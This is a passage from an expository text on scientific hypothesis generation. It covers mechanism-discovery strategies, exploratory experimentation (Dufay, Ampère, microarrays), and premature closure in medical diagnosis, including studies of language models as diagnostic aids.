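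The method also depends on the parts being fairly independent. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them. His example is a building that loses no heat to the outside. Thick walls separate its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose two equal cubicles in one room start at 26 and 14 degrees, and two in the next room start at 12 and 8. After a few hours, the cubicles in the first room will both be at about 20 degrees and those in the second at about 10. After several days, the whole building will be close to 15. Anyone predicting the temperatures in one room over the next hour can ignore the other room, and anyone predicting them over the next week needs only the other room's average. Neither shortcut would work if the walls were as thin as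 the partitions.

In a nearly decomposable organism, a part still does roughly what it did in place after biologists isolate it. Bechtel argues that the parts' independence can be quite weak. Researchers have identified 32 visual areas in the macaque brain. These areas have about 300 connections among them, roughly a third of those possible, yet some deal mainly with colour and others with shape or movement. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on biochemical pathways, defends taking pathways apart but argues that near-decomposability is the wrong condition to apply to them.

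Silberstein and Chemero argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that some explanations in neuroscience involve neither decomposition nor localization. If they are right, a researcher who applies these heuristics to a system that requires such an explanation, whether a brain or an artificial neural network, will produce only false hypotheses, because each one will assign a task to a part.

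### Outlines, modules and chains

Darden (2002), in *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms*, discusses the other strategies in the table. The outline used in schema instantiation is often an analogy with the details removed. For example, biologists knew how a bacterium controls its genes for digesting lactose, the sugar in milk. A repressor protein sits on the DNA and keeps the genes switched off. When lactose binds to the repressor, the repressor changes shape and falls off the DNA, and the genes switch on. The outline is that a repressor blocks a group of genes and a small molecule controls the repressor.

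This outline also suggested how the bacterium controls its genes for making the amino acid tryptophan. The bacterium needs these genes when tryptophan is scarce, so tryptophan must have the opposite effect to the small molecule that controls the lactose genes, and the repressor must bind to the DNA only with tryptophan attached. This hypothesis was correct but did not explain all the experimental results. Biologists had to add another mechanism, attenuation, which adjusts the output of the genes more finely. The outline did not include attenuation because the lactose genes have nothing like it.

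In modular subassembly, the range of possible hypotheses depends on which components people know about. In 1970 biologists discovered reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and could then propose mechanisms in which information returns to the genes. In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues reported that bacteria seemed to produce more of the mutations they needed. One explanation they proposed was that a bacterium makes many variants of an RNA molecule, somehow detects which one works, and copies that one back into its DNA. Nobody explained how the bacterium would detect the working variant, and later research showed that reverse transcriptase was not involved.

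In *Discovering Mechanisms*, Darden also sketched a computer program that would draw on a library of schemas and components. Like DENDRAL, such a program could propose only what its vocabulary allowed. For example, no library would have contained reverse transcriptase before 1970.

Chaining can work without an outline or a stock of components. When James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, they noticed that its bases pair only in specific ways, and immediately reasoned forward from this to how a cell could copy the molecule.

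### Protein synthesis from both ends

A cell makes a protein by joining amino acids, of which there are about twenty kinds, in a particular order. Stegmann (2016) describes two groups of hypotheses, current by 1953, about how cells get the order right. In one, a series of specialised enzymes joined the amino acids, each enzyme adding a particular one. In the other, the amino acids lined up along a template, a molecule that fixed their order. Biochemists and molecular biologists studied protein synthesis from opposite ends.

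According to Darden, the biochemists reasoned backward from the finished protein. Strong chemical bonds hold its amino acids together, and making such bonds takes energy, so they concluded that the amino acids must be in an energy-rich form just before they join. This also matched the outline biochemists used for many other substances, in which enzymes and energy turn the ingredients into a high-energy intermediate that then forms the product.

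*Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA* (Fry, 2022) describes experiments by Paul Zamecnik's group in Boston. Philip Siekevitz, a member of the group, broke up rat liver cells, separated their contents in a centrifuge, and tracked radioactive amino acids as they entered proteins. Most of the radioactivity ended up in the microsomes, membrane fragments carrying ribosomes, the particles where cells assemble proteins. The microsomes could not make protein alone, but they could when Siekevitz added back the fluid left over from the separation, so the fluid had to contain something essential.

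In 1955 Mahlon Hoagland reported that enzymes use ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for many reactions in cells, to turn amino acids into an energy-rich form. This was the intermediate that backward chaining suggested. Then Hoagland, Zamecnik and Mary Stephenson found that the activated amino acids attach to small RNA molecules before they enter a protein. The biochemists' outline included ingredients, energy and enzymes, but it had no role for RNA and did not explain what determines the order of the amino acids.

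The molecular biologists began with that question and reasoned forward from DNA. They thought the sequence of its four kinds of base determined the order of the amino acids in a protein. In 1953 the physicist George Gamow suggested that amino acids fit directly into diamond-shaped cavities in DNA, with a base at each corner. The bases at the two sides form a pair, and there are two kinds of pair. The bases at the top and bottom can combine in ten ways if their order does not matter. This gives 2 × 10 = 20 kinds of cavity, one for each amino acid.

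The match was a coincidence. Crick pointed out that the bases lack features that would distinguish one amino acid from another, such as water-repelling surfaces of different shapes. They have only a pattern of places where hydrogen bonds, a weak kind of chemical link, can form. In early 1955 he therefore proposed that each amino acid travels to the template on a small adaptor that can form the right hydrogen bonds, and that a special enzyme attaches each amino acid to its adaptor. "Adaptor" was a new term of the kind that concerned Hempel, and Crick reached it by reasoning about what the template could and could not do, without following a mechanical rule. His proposal left open how the adaptor releases its amino acid.

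Hoagland first heard of the adaptor hypothesis from Watson in late 1956, and he quickly accepted that his small RNA, now called transfer RNA, was the adaptor. Crick was slower to accept this. He expected an adaptor to be about three bases long, and the Boston molecules had about sixty, so he suggested that enzymes cut them into smaller pieces. The Boston group looked for the pieces and reported in 1960 that it had not found any.

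Both groups had meanwhile misidentified the template because of where RNA had been found in the cell. They knew that proteins form on the ribosomes, and for a long time the available methods detected cytoplasmic RNA only in the microsomes. Biologists concluded that the ribosome's own RNA was the template and that each gene produced its own kind of ribosome, which made one protein. Fry explains that the methods had missed scarcer kinds of RNA, which made up as much as a fifth of the total.

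In 1961 Sydney Brenner, François Jacob and Matthew Meselson found that when a virus infects bacteria, its proteins form on ribosomes the bacteria already had, and a new, short-lived RNA, called messenger RNA, carries the instructions to those ribosomes. Until then, biologists had correctly identified where proteins form but had mistaken the ribosomes' own RNA for the template. By about 1965, according to *Strategies in the Interfield Discovery of the Mechanism of Protein Synthesis* (Darden and Craver, 2006), scientists had combined the results from both ends of the mechanism, DNA and protein, into one account.

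### Strategies drawn from hindsight

Darden calls these strategies "compiled hindsight" and describes them as advisory. The list may be incomplete, no strategy is guaranteed to help in every case, and the scientists in the examples may not have used them, although they could have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the claim that the strategies are sufficient but not necessary for discovering mechanisms. "Sufficient" can only mean enough in some cases, since the proposal about reverse transcriptase was false and the one about tryptophan was incomplete.

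The protein synthesis case gives less support to backward chaining than Darden's account suggests. Fry says Hoagland and Zamecnik had no preconceived idea of the mechanism and set out to take the cell's machinery apart. If so, the backward reasoning is largely a reconstruction, like Hanson's version of Kepler's discovery. Crick reasoned forward from the properties of DNA, but so did Gamow, who was wrong. Philosophers have drawn these strategies mostly from successful research, so we do not know how often the strategies fail.

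Fry argues that detailed predictions about complicated molecular systems have consistently failed because theorists could not include undiscovered components. Fry considers Crick's success a rare exception, and one that had little influence. Brenner recalled biochemists objecting at a 1956 lecture that they would already have found Crick's twenty enzymes if the enzymes existed. Fry found no record of anyone setting out to test the hypothesis.

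The strategies may be more reliable for showing where a hypothesis is needed than for supplying the right one. A gap in a mechanism shows investigators that something is missing from their list, much as the failure of every known nutrient did for Grijns. But a mistaken description can have no obvious gap. When ribosomal RNA was thought to be the template for protein synthesis, there seemed to be no need to look for a messenger.

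A fairer test would use mechanisms that nobody has worked out yet. *The Product Guides the Process* (Darden, Pal and colleagues, 2017) applies the strategies to genetic diseases by drawing the chain of steps from a change in the DNA to the symptoms and marking the unknown steps as black boxes. Researchers identified the gene for cystic fibrosis in 1989 and know that its protein carries chloride ions across cell membranes, but they had not worked out every step from faulty transport to lung disease. More than 160 places in the genome showed a statistical association with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. Some of the DNA changes at these places play no part in the disease and only lie near one that does, so researchers have to ask at each place whether any mechanism starts there.

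## Hypotheses from experiments done without one

The strategies for finding mechanisms start from something the investigator already has, such as an outline or a stock of components. An investigator without these can still experiment by changing one condition after another, noting what happens, and looking for a rule. In the mid-1990s Friedrich Steinle, Richard Burian and Rose-Mary Sargent independently called this exploratory experimentation. It differs from the kind of experimentation Popper recommended, in which theorists put definite questions to experimenters, who try to exclude all other questions.

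Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, describes it as typical of periods when scientists have no theory of a subject, or even no suitable concepts for it. Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, finds four features in Steinle's account:

1. The experimenter varies the conditions systematically.
2. The aim is to find regularities, often of the form "if this, then that".
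3. Stating these regularities often requires new concepts or changes to old ones.
4. The experimenter tries to build an arrangement that contains only the conditions necessary for the effect, so that it shows the rule plainly.

Burian's example was the Belgian embryologist Jean Brachet. Elliott reports that Brachet's group disturbed the normal workings of cells and looked for correlations between where and when nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) appeared and the changes that followed. In the early 1940s Brachet concluded that RNA is essential to making proteins. Krebs also explored this way for long periods, and KEKADA simulated some of that work.

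### Dufay's two electricities

One of Steinle's main cases is Charles Dufay's work on electricity in the 1730s. At the time, experimenters usually produced electricity by rubbing a glass tube, and recognised it because the tube attracted small objects. A few had also reported repulsion, but others attributed this to attraction by a neighbouring body.

Dufay first asked which materials could become electric. Earlier investigators had listed which materials became electric when rubbed and which did not, and some had noticed that warmth and dryness helped. Dufay made every material he could get as warm and dry as possible, then rubbed it. Many materials on the second list turned out to belong on the first, and he concluded that everything one can rub becomes electric, except metals.

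Next he studied repulsion. He changed the surroundings to rule out the influence of neighbouring bodies, and kept a piece of gold leaf hovering above a rubbed glass tube. To find out when bodies attract and when they repel, he varied how he electrified them and how strongly, their size and material, what they rested on, and the distance between them. Most of the results fitted no rule he could state. The one rule he found, for a special case, was that an electrified body attracts one that is not electrified, then repels it after passing some electricity to it.

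Then he brought a third electrified object near the hovering leaf. Glass repelled the leaf, but copal, a hard resin, attracted it. Dufay wrote that this disconcerted him prodigiously. He tried many other materials and found that each behaved either like glass or like resin. He therefore proposed that there are two electricities:

| | Second body has glass electricity | Second body has resin electricity |
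|---|---|---|
| **First body has glass electricity** | Repel | Attract |
| **First body has resin electricity** | Attract | Repel |

This explains why the earlier results looked irregular. Each body attracts some electrified bodies and repels others, so nobody could find the pattern by tracking only one body's material. The special case also follows from the new rule, because the gold leaf got its electricity from the glass tube and so had the same kind.

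Dufay could not have begun by testing this hypothesis, because stating it required a distinction that nobody had drawn. He also kept theories about the hidden cause of electricity out of this work, since he thought it hopeless to look for causes before finding the few simple rules that the effects follow. Benjamin Franklin later explained the two kinds of electricity as a surplus and a shortage of a single fluid. Others thought there were two fluids, but both sides accepted Dufay's distinction.

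Dufay wrongly concluded that the kind of electricity a body acquires through rubbing depends only on its own material. In the 1750s the English experimenter John Canton found that roughened glass could acquire either kind, depending on what he rubbed it with. Exploratory experiments can't reveal that a condition matters unless someone varies it.

### A needle that turned sideways

In July 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted announced that a wire connected to a battery deflects a compass needle. Others easily repeated the experiment but struggled to describe the result, as Steinle's *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016) explains. Physicists were used to attraction and repulsion, and the needle's movement seemed to be neither. Describing the positions of the battery, wire and needle by the points of the compass often took half a page, and the description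 applied only to that experiment.

In Paris, André-Marie Ampère moved the needle around the wire and devised a mounting that kept the earth's magnetism from turning it. The needle then always settled at right angles to the wire. Ampère replaced the long descriptions of which way it pointed with a single rule, which gave the current a left and a right. If you lie along the wire facing the needle, with the current entering at your feet and leaving at your head, the needle's north pole turns to your left, wherever the needle is.

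The same effect led Michael Faraday in London to quite different concepts, although he and Ampère worked about a year apart and knew something of each other's research. By the mid-nineteenth century, Ampère's followers explained electricity and magnetism by forces that act at a distance between tiny elements of current, while Faraday explained them by lines of force that act only where they touch. Exploratory experiments can therefore show that old concepts are inadequate without determining which new ones should replace them.

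### Thinking by handling things

Magnani described manipulative abduction, in which people think through doing. By handling an object or a drawing, they get information they could not have stated beforehand, and this leads them to a hypothesis.

One of Magnani's examples comes from Immanuel Kant, who asked how someone might discover what the angles of a triangle add up to. Thinking about the definition of a triangle does not help, so a geometer draws a triangle ABC and extends the side BC beyond C, which creates a new angle outside the triangle. A line drawn through C parallel to AB splits this outside angle into two parts, one equal to the angle at A and the other to the angle at B. The two parts and the triangle's own angle at C make a straight line, so the three angles of the triangle add up to 180 degrees.

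Manipulative abduction avoids Frankfurt's objection that the hypothesis must already appear in the premises, because the geometer starts by drawing a line rather than by stating anything about 180 degrees. But somebody had to think of drawing that particular line. Magnani mentions heuristics that can help, such as following up anything odd, looking at a thing from another side and rearranging its parts, though a person could follow all of them without drawing the parallel.

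### Measuring thousands of things at once

Modern instruments can reduce the need to choose what to measure. In *Exploratory Experiments* (2005), the philosopher Laura Franklin compares two studies of yeast to show how. She calls an instrument narrow if it takes one or a few measurements per trial, and wide if it measures many features of a system at once.

In 1981 the biologist Lynna Hereford and her colleagues studied histones, the proteins around which DNA winds. They knew that a yeast cell's histone production varies as the cell prepares to divide. Either the amount of histone messenger RNA varies, or the cell translates a steady amount into protein at varying rates. They measured the messenger RNA every few minutes with a Northern blot, which detects one particular kind of RNA, and found that the amount varied greatly.

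In 1998 Paul Spellman and colleagues used DNA microarrays, glass slides with spots that each bind the copies of one gene's messenger RNA. They took about 400,000 measurements covering virtually all the messenger RNA in the cell. They found about 800 genes whose messenger RNA levels varied with the cell division cycle, while two decades of work with methods that measured fewer genes at once had identified about 100. Hereford's group had believed that only a few genes behaved this way, which gave them little reason to look at the rest. After the experiment, Spellman's group compared the stretches of DNA that control the 800 genes, found similarities, and proposed that these explain why the genes behave alike.

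Franklin attributes the difference to efficiency. With a narrow instrument, a biologist who picks a gene and a treatment at random will probably find no effect, so a hypothesis about where to look saves much time. With a wide instrument, almost any treatment will change something the instrument measures. Franklin recalls George Darwin, a son of Charles, who reportedly said that people should occasionally try a crazy experiment, such as playing the trumpet to the tulips every morning. That experiment involves neither a wide instrument nor any idea of what might respond.

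Wide instruments also produce more false leads. A statistical test that wrongly picks out 5 per cent of the genes that do not vary could pick out about 300 of yeast's 6,000 genes by chance. Biologists therefore need new data to test a hypothesis they found this way.

### How free of theory?

Spellman's group still relied on theory. They knew the phases of cell division and that cells change by using different genes at different times. Franklin therefore distinguishes background theory, which indicates what kinds of thing might matter, from local theory, which concerns the particular objects under study. Hereford had both, while Spellman had only background theory. Franklin thinks background theory is crucial to successful exploration because it helps people choose among infinitely many possible experiments.

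The investigators in Steinle's cases had less to rely on, because their concepts were in doubt. Even so, Dufay inherited the idea that warmth and dryness matter, and Ampère knew how magnets behave. Elliott considers the objection that experiments are not exploratory if the investigators know what effect they are looking for, as toxicologists do. He replies that this was sometimes true in Steinle's cases too, and that the investigators still did not know when and how the effect would occur. His reply seems right. An exploratory experimenter needs some idea of what to vary and what to watch, but can do without a hypothesis about how they are connected.

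### An unknown key on a toy tank

Historians have to reconstruct how Dufay or Ampère worked, but psychologists can watch people explore. Dunbar and Klahr (1988), in *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, treat discovery as a search through two spaces, possible hypotheses and possible experiments. They taught 20 students with some programming experience to use BigTrak, a toy tank with a keypad. Its programs are series of instructions such as "forward 2" or "fire 3". The students then had 45 minutes to work out what the remaining key, RPT, does when given a number N. They thought aloud and had to state a hypothesis before first trying the key.

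RPT repeats the last N instructions once. Nobody guessed this at the start, and 17 students supposed that N was the number of repetitions, as it is for a key like "fire". Some experiments could separate the possibilities much better than others. Here is what five hypotheses predict for a program of four instructions, a, b, c and d, followed by RPT 2:

| Hypothesis | What the tank would do |
|---|---|
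| Repeats the whole program N times | abcd abcd abcd |
| Repeats the last instruction N times | abcd d d |
| Repeats the whole program once | abcd abcd |
| Repeats the last instruction once | abcd d |
| Repeats the last N instructions once (correct) | abcd cd |

If the program is just the instruction a followed by RPT 1, all five hypotheses predict "a a", so the experiment can't distinguish between them. The informative programs had at least three instructions and an N between 1 and the length of the program.

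Nineteen of the 20 students found the rule. Dunbar and Klahr divided them into two groups by how they gave up the idea that N counts repetitions:

| | Experimenters | Theorists |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 13 | 7 |
| Average minutes | 24.5 | 11.4 |
| Average number of experiments | 18.4 | 9.3 |
| Experiments without a stated hypothesis | 6.1 | 0.8 |

The Theorists noticed that the tank sometimes repeated one instruction and sometimes the whole program. They inferred that N might determine how much the tank repeats, and usually reached the correct rule at once. The Experimenters ran out of hypotheses, then changed N and the length of the program until they happened on a combination that showed the last N instructions repeating. All but one of the 20 students (13 Experimenters and 7 Theorists) succeeded.

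People may start exploring only when they cannot think of another hypothesis, so the Theorists' speed does not prove that theirs is the better strategy. A second study supports this explanation. Ten other students had to list all the ways the key might work before they tried it, and five listed the correct rule. The other five found it only after running an informative experiment. All ten succeeded, and they averaged 6.2 minutes once they began experimenting, compared with about 20 in the first study. The groups were small, but making a list first probably helped.

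Exploration also requires a willingness to give up the old idea. Twenty-two children aged 8 to 11 tried the task, and only two found the rule. The children ran informative programs 17 per cent of the time, as often as the adults did. But the 20 who failed always took N to be a number of repetitions. Three of them saw the tank repeat two instructions after RPT 2 and decided that it always repeats the last two instructions N times. Fourteen children, including the two who were right, said they were certain of their answer.

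The students also had an easier task than Ampère because they already had words for everything the tank did. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) adds two more spaces that scientists search, one of ways to represent data and one of types of experiment. Ampère was searching the first when he defined a left and right of the current, and the second when he mounted the needle in a new way.

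### Where exploration runs out

Exploration works best when trials are easy to run and give the same result each time. The students ran about one program a minute, and Dufay could always test another object by rubbing it. Researchers who experiment on AI systems are often in a similar position, since they can rerun a system with one small change.

The method can still fail when there are too many variables. Elliott describes a plan for testing whether nanoparticles, which are less than about 100 nanometres across, are toxic. The plan lists 15 properties to measure, including size, shape, surface charge and how the particles were stored. With only two settings for each, there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations, and the plan also covers many kinds of tissue. Changing one property at a time from a fixed starting point would take only 16 trials, but it would miss effects that depend on a combination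 of properties. Dufay took a long time to find his rule, even though it depended on a combination of just two materials.

An investigator can also measure the wrong thing. Toxicologists traditionally measured a dose by its mass and found that a larger dose does more harm. But a smaller mass of nanoparticles can do as much harm or more if its total surface area is larger. Halving the diameter of round particles doubles the surface area of a given mass, so someone who recorded only mass would see harm vary for no apparent reason.

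Wide instruments have the same limitation, because they take many measurements of the same kind. A microarray measures messenger RNA, so it cannot show that a gene is regulated if its messenger RNA stays constant while the cell changes how fast it translates that RNA into protein. This was one of the two possibilities for histones that Hereford's group set out to distinguish. If it had been true, Spellman's catalogue of 800 genes would have left histones out.

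## Early hypotheses and premature closure in medical diagnosis

Dufay lacked the concepts to describe his results, whereas a doctor has to choose among thousands of named diseases, many of which can cause a common complaint such as tiredness. Most diagnosis is therefore selective abduction, the choice of an explanation from an existing stock, but the doctor can still fail to think of the right one.

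### The first few minutes

Medical textbooks used to advise doctors to gather the facts first and consider diagnoses afterwards. In the early 1970s, groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University in Canada watched doctors work with actors who played patients. The Michigan doctors thought aloud, while the McMaster doctors recalled their thoughts as they watched a recording of the consultation. Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka published the Michigan results in 1978 as *Medical Problem Solving*.

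Norman (2005) summarises both groups' findings in *Research in clinical reasoning*. Within a few minutes, doctors had several possible diagnoses in mind, and they used the rest of the consultation to test them. Barrows, Norman and colleagues (1982) confirmed the pattern outside specialist hospitals in *The clinical reasoning of randomly selected physicians in general medical practice*. They sent simulated patients to 37 randomly chosen family doctors and general internists and analysed 62 consultations. The doctors consistently formed several hypotheses early and asked questions to help them choose, instead of working through a standard list.

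These early hypotheses are often right. In *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988), Gruppen and colleagues examined 119 primary care consultations. Doctors thought of the correct diagnosis from the patient's opening complaint alone in 78 per cent of consultations, and after hearing the rest of the history in another 16 per cent. Physical examination and rapid laboratory tests mostly helped eliminate alternatives.

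According to Norman, the accuracy of the early hypotheses strongly predicted the final diagnosis. Experienced doctors produced better hypotheses than novices, but not more of them, and not faster. Neufeld, Norman and colleagues found much the same when they compared medical students at different stages with practising doctors. Most measures of how the students conducted a consultation were unrelated to their level of training. The exception was a score for the content of their hypotheses, which rose with training and was associated with better results.

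### Recognising a case

*Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* (Servant-Miklos, 2018) recounts that Elstein and Shulman expected experts to be better at forming and testing hypotheses, but found instead that experts knew more about the particular problem. Success on one case also only weakly predicted success on the next, with correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3, which is hard to explain if diagnosis depends on a general skill.

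The rival account is that doctors diagnose by pattern recognition. A doctor who has seen many cases of shingles recognises the next one much as anyone recognises a chair, by retrieving a similar example from memory without noticing. Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, describe an experiment in which doctors saw heart tracings and chest X-rays for between 175 milliseconds and a second. The doctors correctly judged whether each was normal in roughly 70 to 83 per cent of cases, and longer viewing helped only a little.

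Norman also reports a comparison in which diagnoses made by pattern recognition were accurate more often than those made by forming and testing hypotheses. But doctors probably recognise the cases they know well and reason step by step about the ones that puzzle them, so the comparison does not show that recognition is the better method.

The two accounts are compatible, because recognition explains where doctors' hypotheses come from and testing explains what doctors do with them. Allal's 1973 dissertation from the Michigan project, *Training of Medical Students in a Problem-Solving Skill*, supports this combination. Allal showed experienced doctors films of the first four to six minutes of consultations and concluded that their hypotheses came mainly from direct association, with little planned search. The hypotheses ranged from as broad as "organic disorder" to as narrow as a heart attack,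 so doctors could hold a broad hypothesis that covered diseases they had not yet thought of. This is close to Hanson's idea of having reasons for a kind of hypothesis.

Allal then tried to teach the skill to 48 second-year students, randomly divided into three groups of 16. Two groups practised on the films in three weekly sessions and compared their hypotheses with the doctors'. One of these groups also heard recordings of how the doctors had reached theirs. A week later, both trained groups did better on new films than the untrained group, and the recordings made no difference. Hypotheses that most of the doctors had listed earned the most points, so the students learned to think of what experienced doctors think of. Such training would not help with a disease that the doctors had overlooked.

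### Counting premature closure

A doctor who recognises a disease quickly may settle on a diagnosis too soon. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine*, define premature closure as the failure to go on considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. They collected 100 diagnostic errors from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety had injured the patient, and 33 patients had died. The researchers read the records and, where they could, interviewed the doctors to identify what had contributed to each error. In seven cases nobody was at fault. In the other 93 they found 548 contributing factors, about six per case. Faults in reasoning or perception played a part in 74 of the 100 cases. Premature closure was the most common cause, and inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

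These figures cover only known errors, so they cannot show how often doctors settle on a diagnosis too early. AHRQ PSNet's *Possible Probable Sure Wrong* gives typical estimates of 10 to 15 per cent for diagnostic errors of all kinds, and warns that neither autopsies nor malpractice cases give a complete count.

Later work is less uniform. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, doctors worked through five simulated cases and got 52 of 111 diagnoses wrong. Premature closure was the leading cause in only one case, an adrenal tumour, where it accounted for six of the eight errors. Definitions also differ. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of research on emergency care outside hospital, describes premature closure as accepting a diagnosis without enough information. A doctor who has considered every reasonable alternative can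 still close prematurely by this definition, but not by Graber's.

Hindsight is a more serious difficulty. Laura Zwaan and colleagues asked experts on diagnostic error to review cases in which two diagnoses were equally probable. The versions of each case differed only in the ending, which revealed whether the doctor had been right. The experts found about twice as many biases in the same reasoning when the doctor had been wrong. Their agreement on which biases were present was no better than chance.

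Studying only diagnostic errors can make premature closure look more harmful than it is. Suppose doctors settle on their first idea in 100 cases and are right in 90. A reviewer who sees only the ten errors will find early stopping in every one and may blame it. But if doctors who keep looking in similar cases are also wrong one time in ten, stopping early did not make errors more likely. To learn whether it does, researchers need to examine correct diagnoses too, or run an experiment.

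### An experiment on stopping early

*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 58 fourth-year medical students each diagnosed 12 written cases. Some cases contained a conspicuous but misleading detail, either at the beginning or at the end. For example, one patient with liver cirrhosis had had an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier, and students could wrongly conclude that the cancer had returned. The researchers scored each answer as right (1), partly right (0.5) or wrong (0), and timed the reading.

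| | No misleading detail | Detail at the beginning | Detail at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Errors that followed the misleading detail | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Seconds per word | 0.490 | 0.436 | 0.463 |

Students read about 11 per cent faster when the misleading detail came first, which suggests that they settled on an answer and paid less attention to the rest. If the detail had made them weigh competing diagnoses, they should have slowed down. But a misleading detail at the end misled students almost as often without a significant change in reading time, so people can be misled without stopping early. The researchers had also told the students to work quickly and said that first impressions are often correct, which may have encouraged the effect.

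Someone else's hypothesis can also end an inquiry too early. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, a randomised trial with a patient simulator, doctors who were given a wrong diagnosis beforehand often reached a wrong diagnosis themselves. Those given any diagnosis, right or wrong, asked fewer questions and rarely probed the diagnosis they had been given.

### Slowing down, checklists and reflection

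Pelaccia and colleagues review trials of remedies for premature closure and find that extra time and instructions to be thorough did not improve accuracy. Neither did teaching about biases. In one randomised trial, senior medical students who had learned strategies for catching their own biases made as many errors as students who had not. Checklists of biases did not help doctors interpret heart tracings either.

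Pelaccia and colleagues conclude that diagnostic errors come mainly from a lack of knowledge, a view several of them have long defended. Graber, by contrast, found that inadequate knowledge was uncommon. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as knowledge. If a doctor can describe a disease when asked but does not think of it when a patient has it, Graber would probably count that doctor as having the knowledge, while Pelaccia and colleagues would not. They recommend practising on mixed examples of diseases that look alike. Students who learned to read heart tracings this way were about 50 per cent more accurate on a new test.

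Other remedies make the doctor produce or read alternative diagnoses. In deliberate reflection, doctors write down their first diagnosis and list the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those they would expect but do not see. They then do the same for other diagnoses. Mamede and colleagues tested this with 36 residents (doctors in specialist training) in *Effect of Availability Bias and Reflective Reasoning on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2010). Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on cases that resembled one they had just seen but had a different cause, compared with 2.19 on other cases. Reflecting on the cases afterwards improved their diagnoses.

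A checklist of diseases gives doctors alternatives to consider. In a pilot trial described in Veeva's *Diagnostic Time Out*, doctors were asked to pause for two minutes after examining a patient and read a list of possible causes for the complaint. The trial had ten doctors and 100 patients, too few to detect a modest benefit. Staal and colleagues pooled trials of such reasoning aids in a 2022 meta-analysis and found an average gain of 0.20 standard deviations, which means the average doctor using an aid would do better than about 58 per cent of doctors without one.

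### Lists made by software

In *Enhancement of Clinicians' Diagnostic Reasoning by Computer-Based Consultation* (1999), Friedman, Elstein and colleagues gave 216 medical students, residents and senior doctors difficult cases to diagnose before and after consulting a program that lists possible diagnoses. The participants' own lists included the correct diagnosis 39.5 per cent of the time before and 45.4 per cent after.

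Doctors seem to benefit more from a list of possible diagnoses if they see it before making their own. In *Early Diagnostic Suggestions Improve Accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou and colleagues (2015) randomly divided 297 British family doctors into three groups. Those who worked unaided diagnosed 63 per cent of simulated patients correctly, compared with 69 per cent for those who saw a list at the start and 64 per cent for those who saw it only after making their own diagnosis. A doctor who sees the list late has to give up an existing hypothesis to benefit from it.

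Language models can produce much better lists of possible diagnoses than doctors do. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 302 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Twenty doctors first listed up to ten possible diagnoses unaided, then revised their lists with either a search engine or a search engine and a language model. The correct diagnosis appeared in 33.6 per cent of unaided lists, 44.4 per cent of lists revised with search alone and 51.7 per cent of lists revised with search and the model. The model's own lists included it in 59.1 per cent of cases, so doctors using the model sometimes left out a correct diagnosis it had given them.

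In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found an even wider gap between how well a model performed alone and how much it helped doctors. They randomly assigned 50 doctors to use either the usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4, and graded their reasoning as well as their final diagnoses. The median score was 74 per cent without GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

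How doctors use the model makes a difference. Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomised 70 clinicians and had the system compare its own opinion with the clinician's. Clinicians averaged 85 per cent when they saw the system's opinion first, 82 per cent when they gave their own first, and 75 per cent with ordinary resources.

Most of the diagnostic improvement from GPT-4 to o1-preview, a later OpenAI model, seems to come from listing the right disease more often, and a smaller part from better ranking. In 2023, GPT-4 included the correct diagnosis in 64 per cent of a set of published cases and ranked it first in 39 per cent. Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, found that o1-preview included it in 78 per cent and ranked it first in 52 per cent. When the correct diagnosis was on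 its list, GPT-4 ranked it first about 61 per cent of the time. At that rate, o1-preview would have ranked it first in about 48 per cent of all cases, so better lists account for roughly nine points of the 13-point gain in correct first choices. This is only an estimate, because the two sets of cases were not identical.

### Whether the systems close early

In these tests the model received the whole case at once, whereas a real doctor has to decide what to ask and when to stop, and premature closure causes harm in those decisions. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 published cases into step-by-step exercises in which the diagnostician requests each piece of information and pays for each test. Practising doctors, who could not use search engines or other aids, diagnosed about 20 per cent correctly. OpenAI's o3 model reached 79 per cent,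 but spent more than twice as much on tests.

The models sometimes fixed on an early idea. In one case, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitiser, but o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered brain scans, and gave a wrong diagnosis. The researchers then had the model act as a panel, with one member keeping a ranked list of hypotheses and another arguing against the leading one. The panel asked about substances the patient could have swallowed in hospital and found the cause for less than a quarter of the cost. Across all cases, the panel hardly changed o3's accuracy but raised that of other models by an average of 11 points. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models settle on a diagnosis too early.

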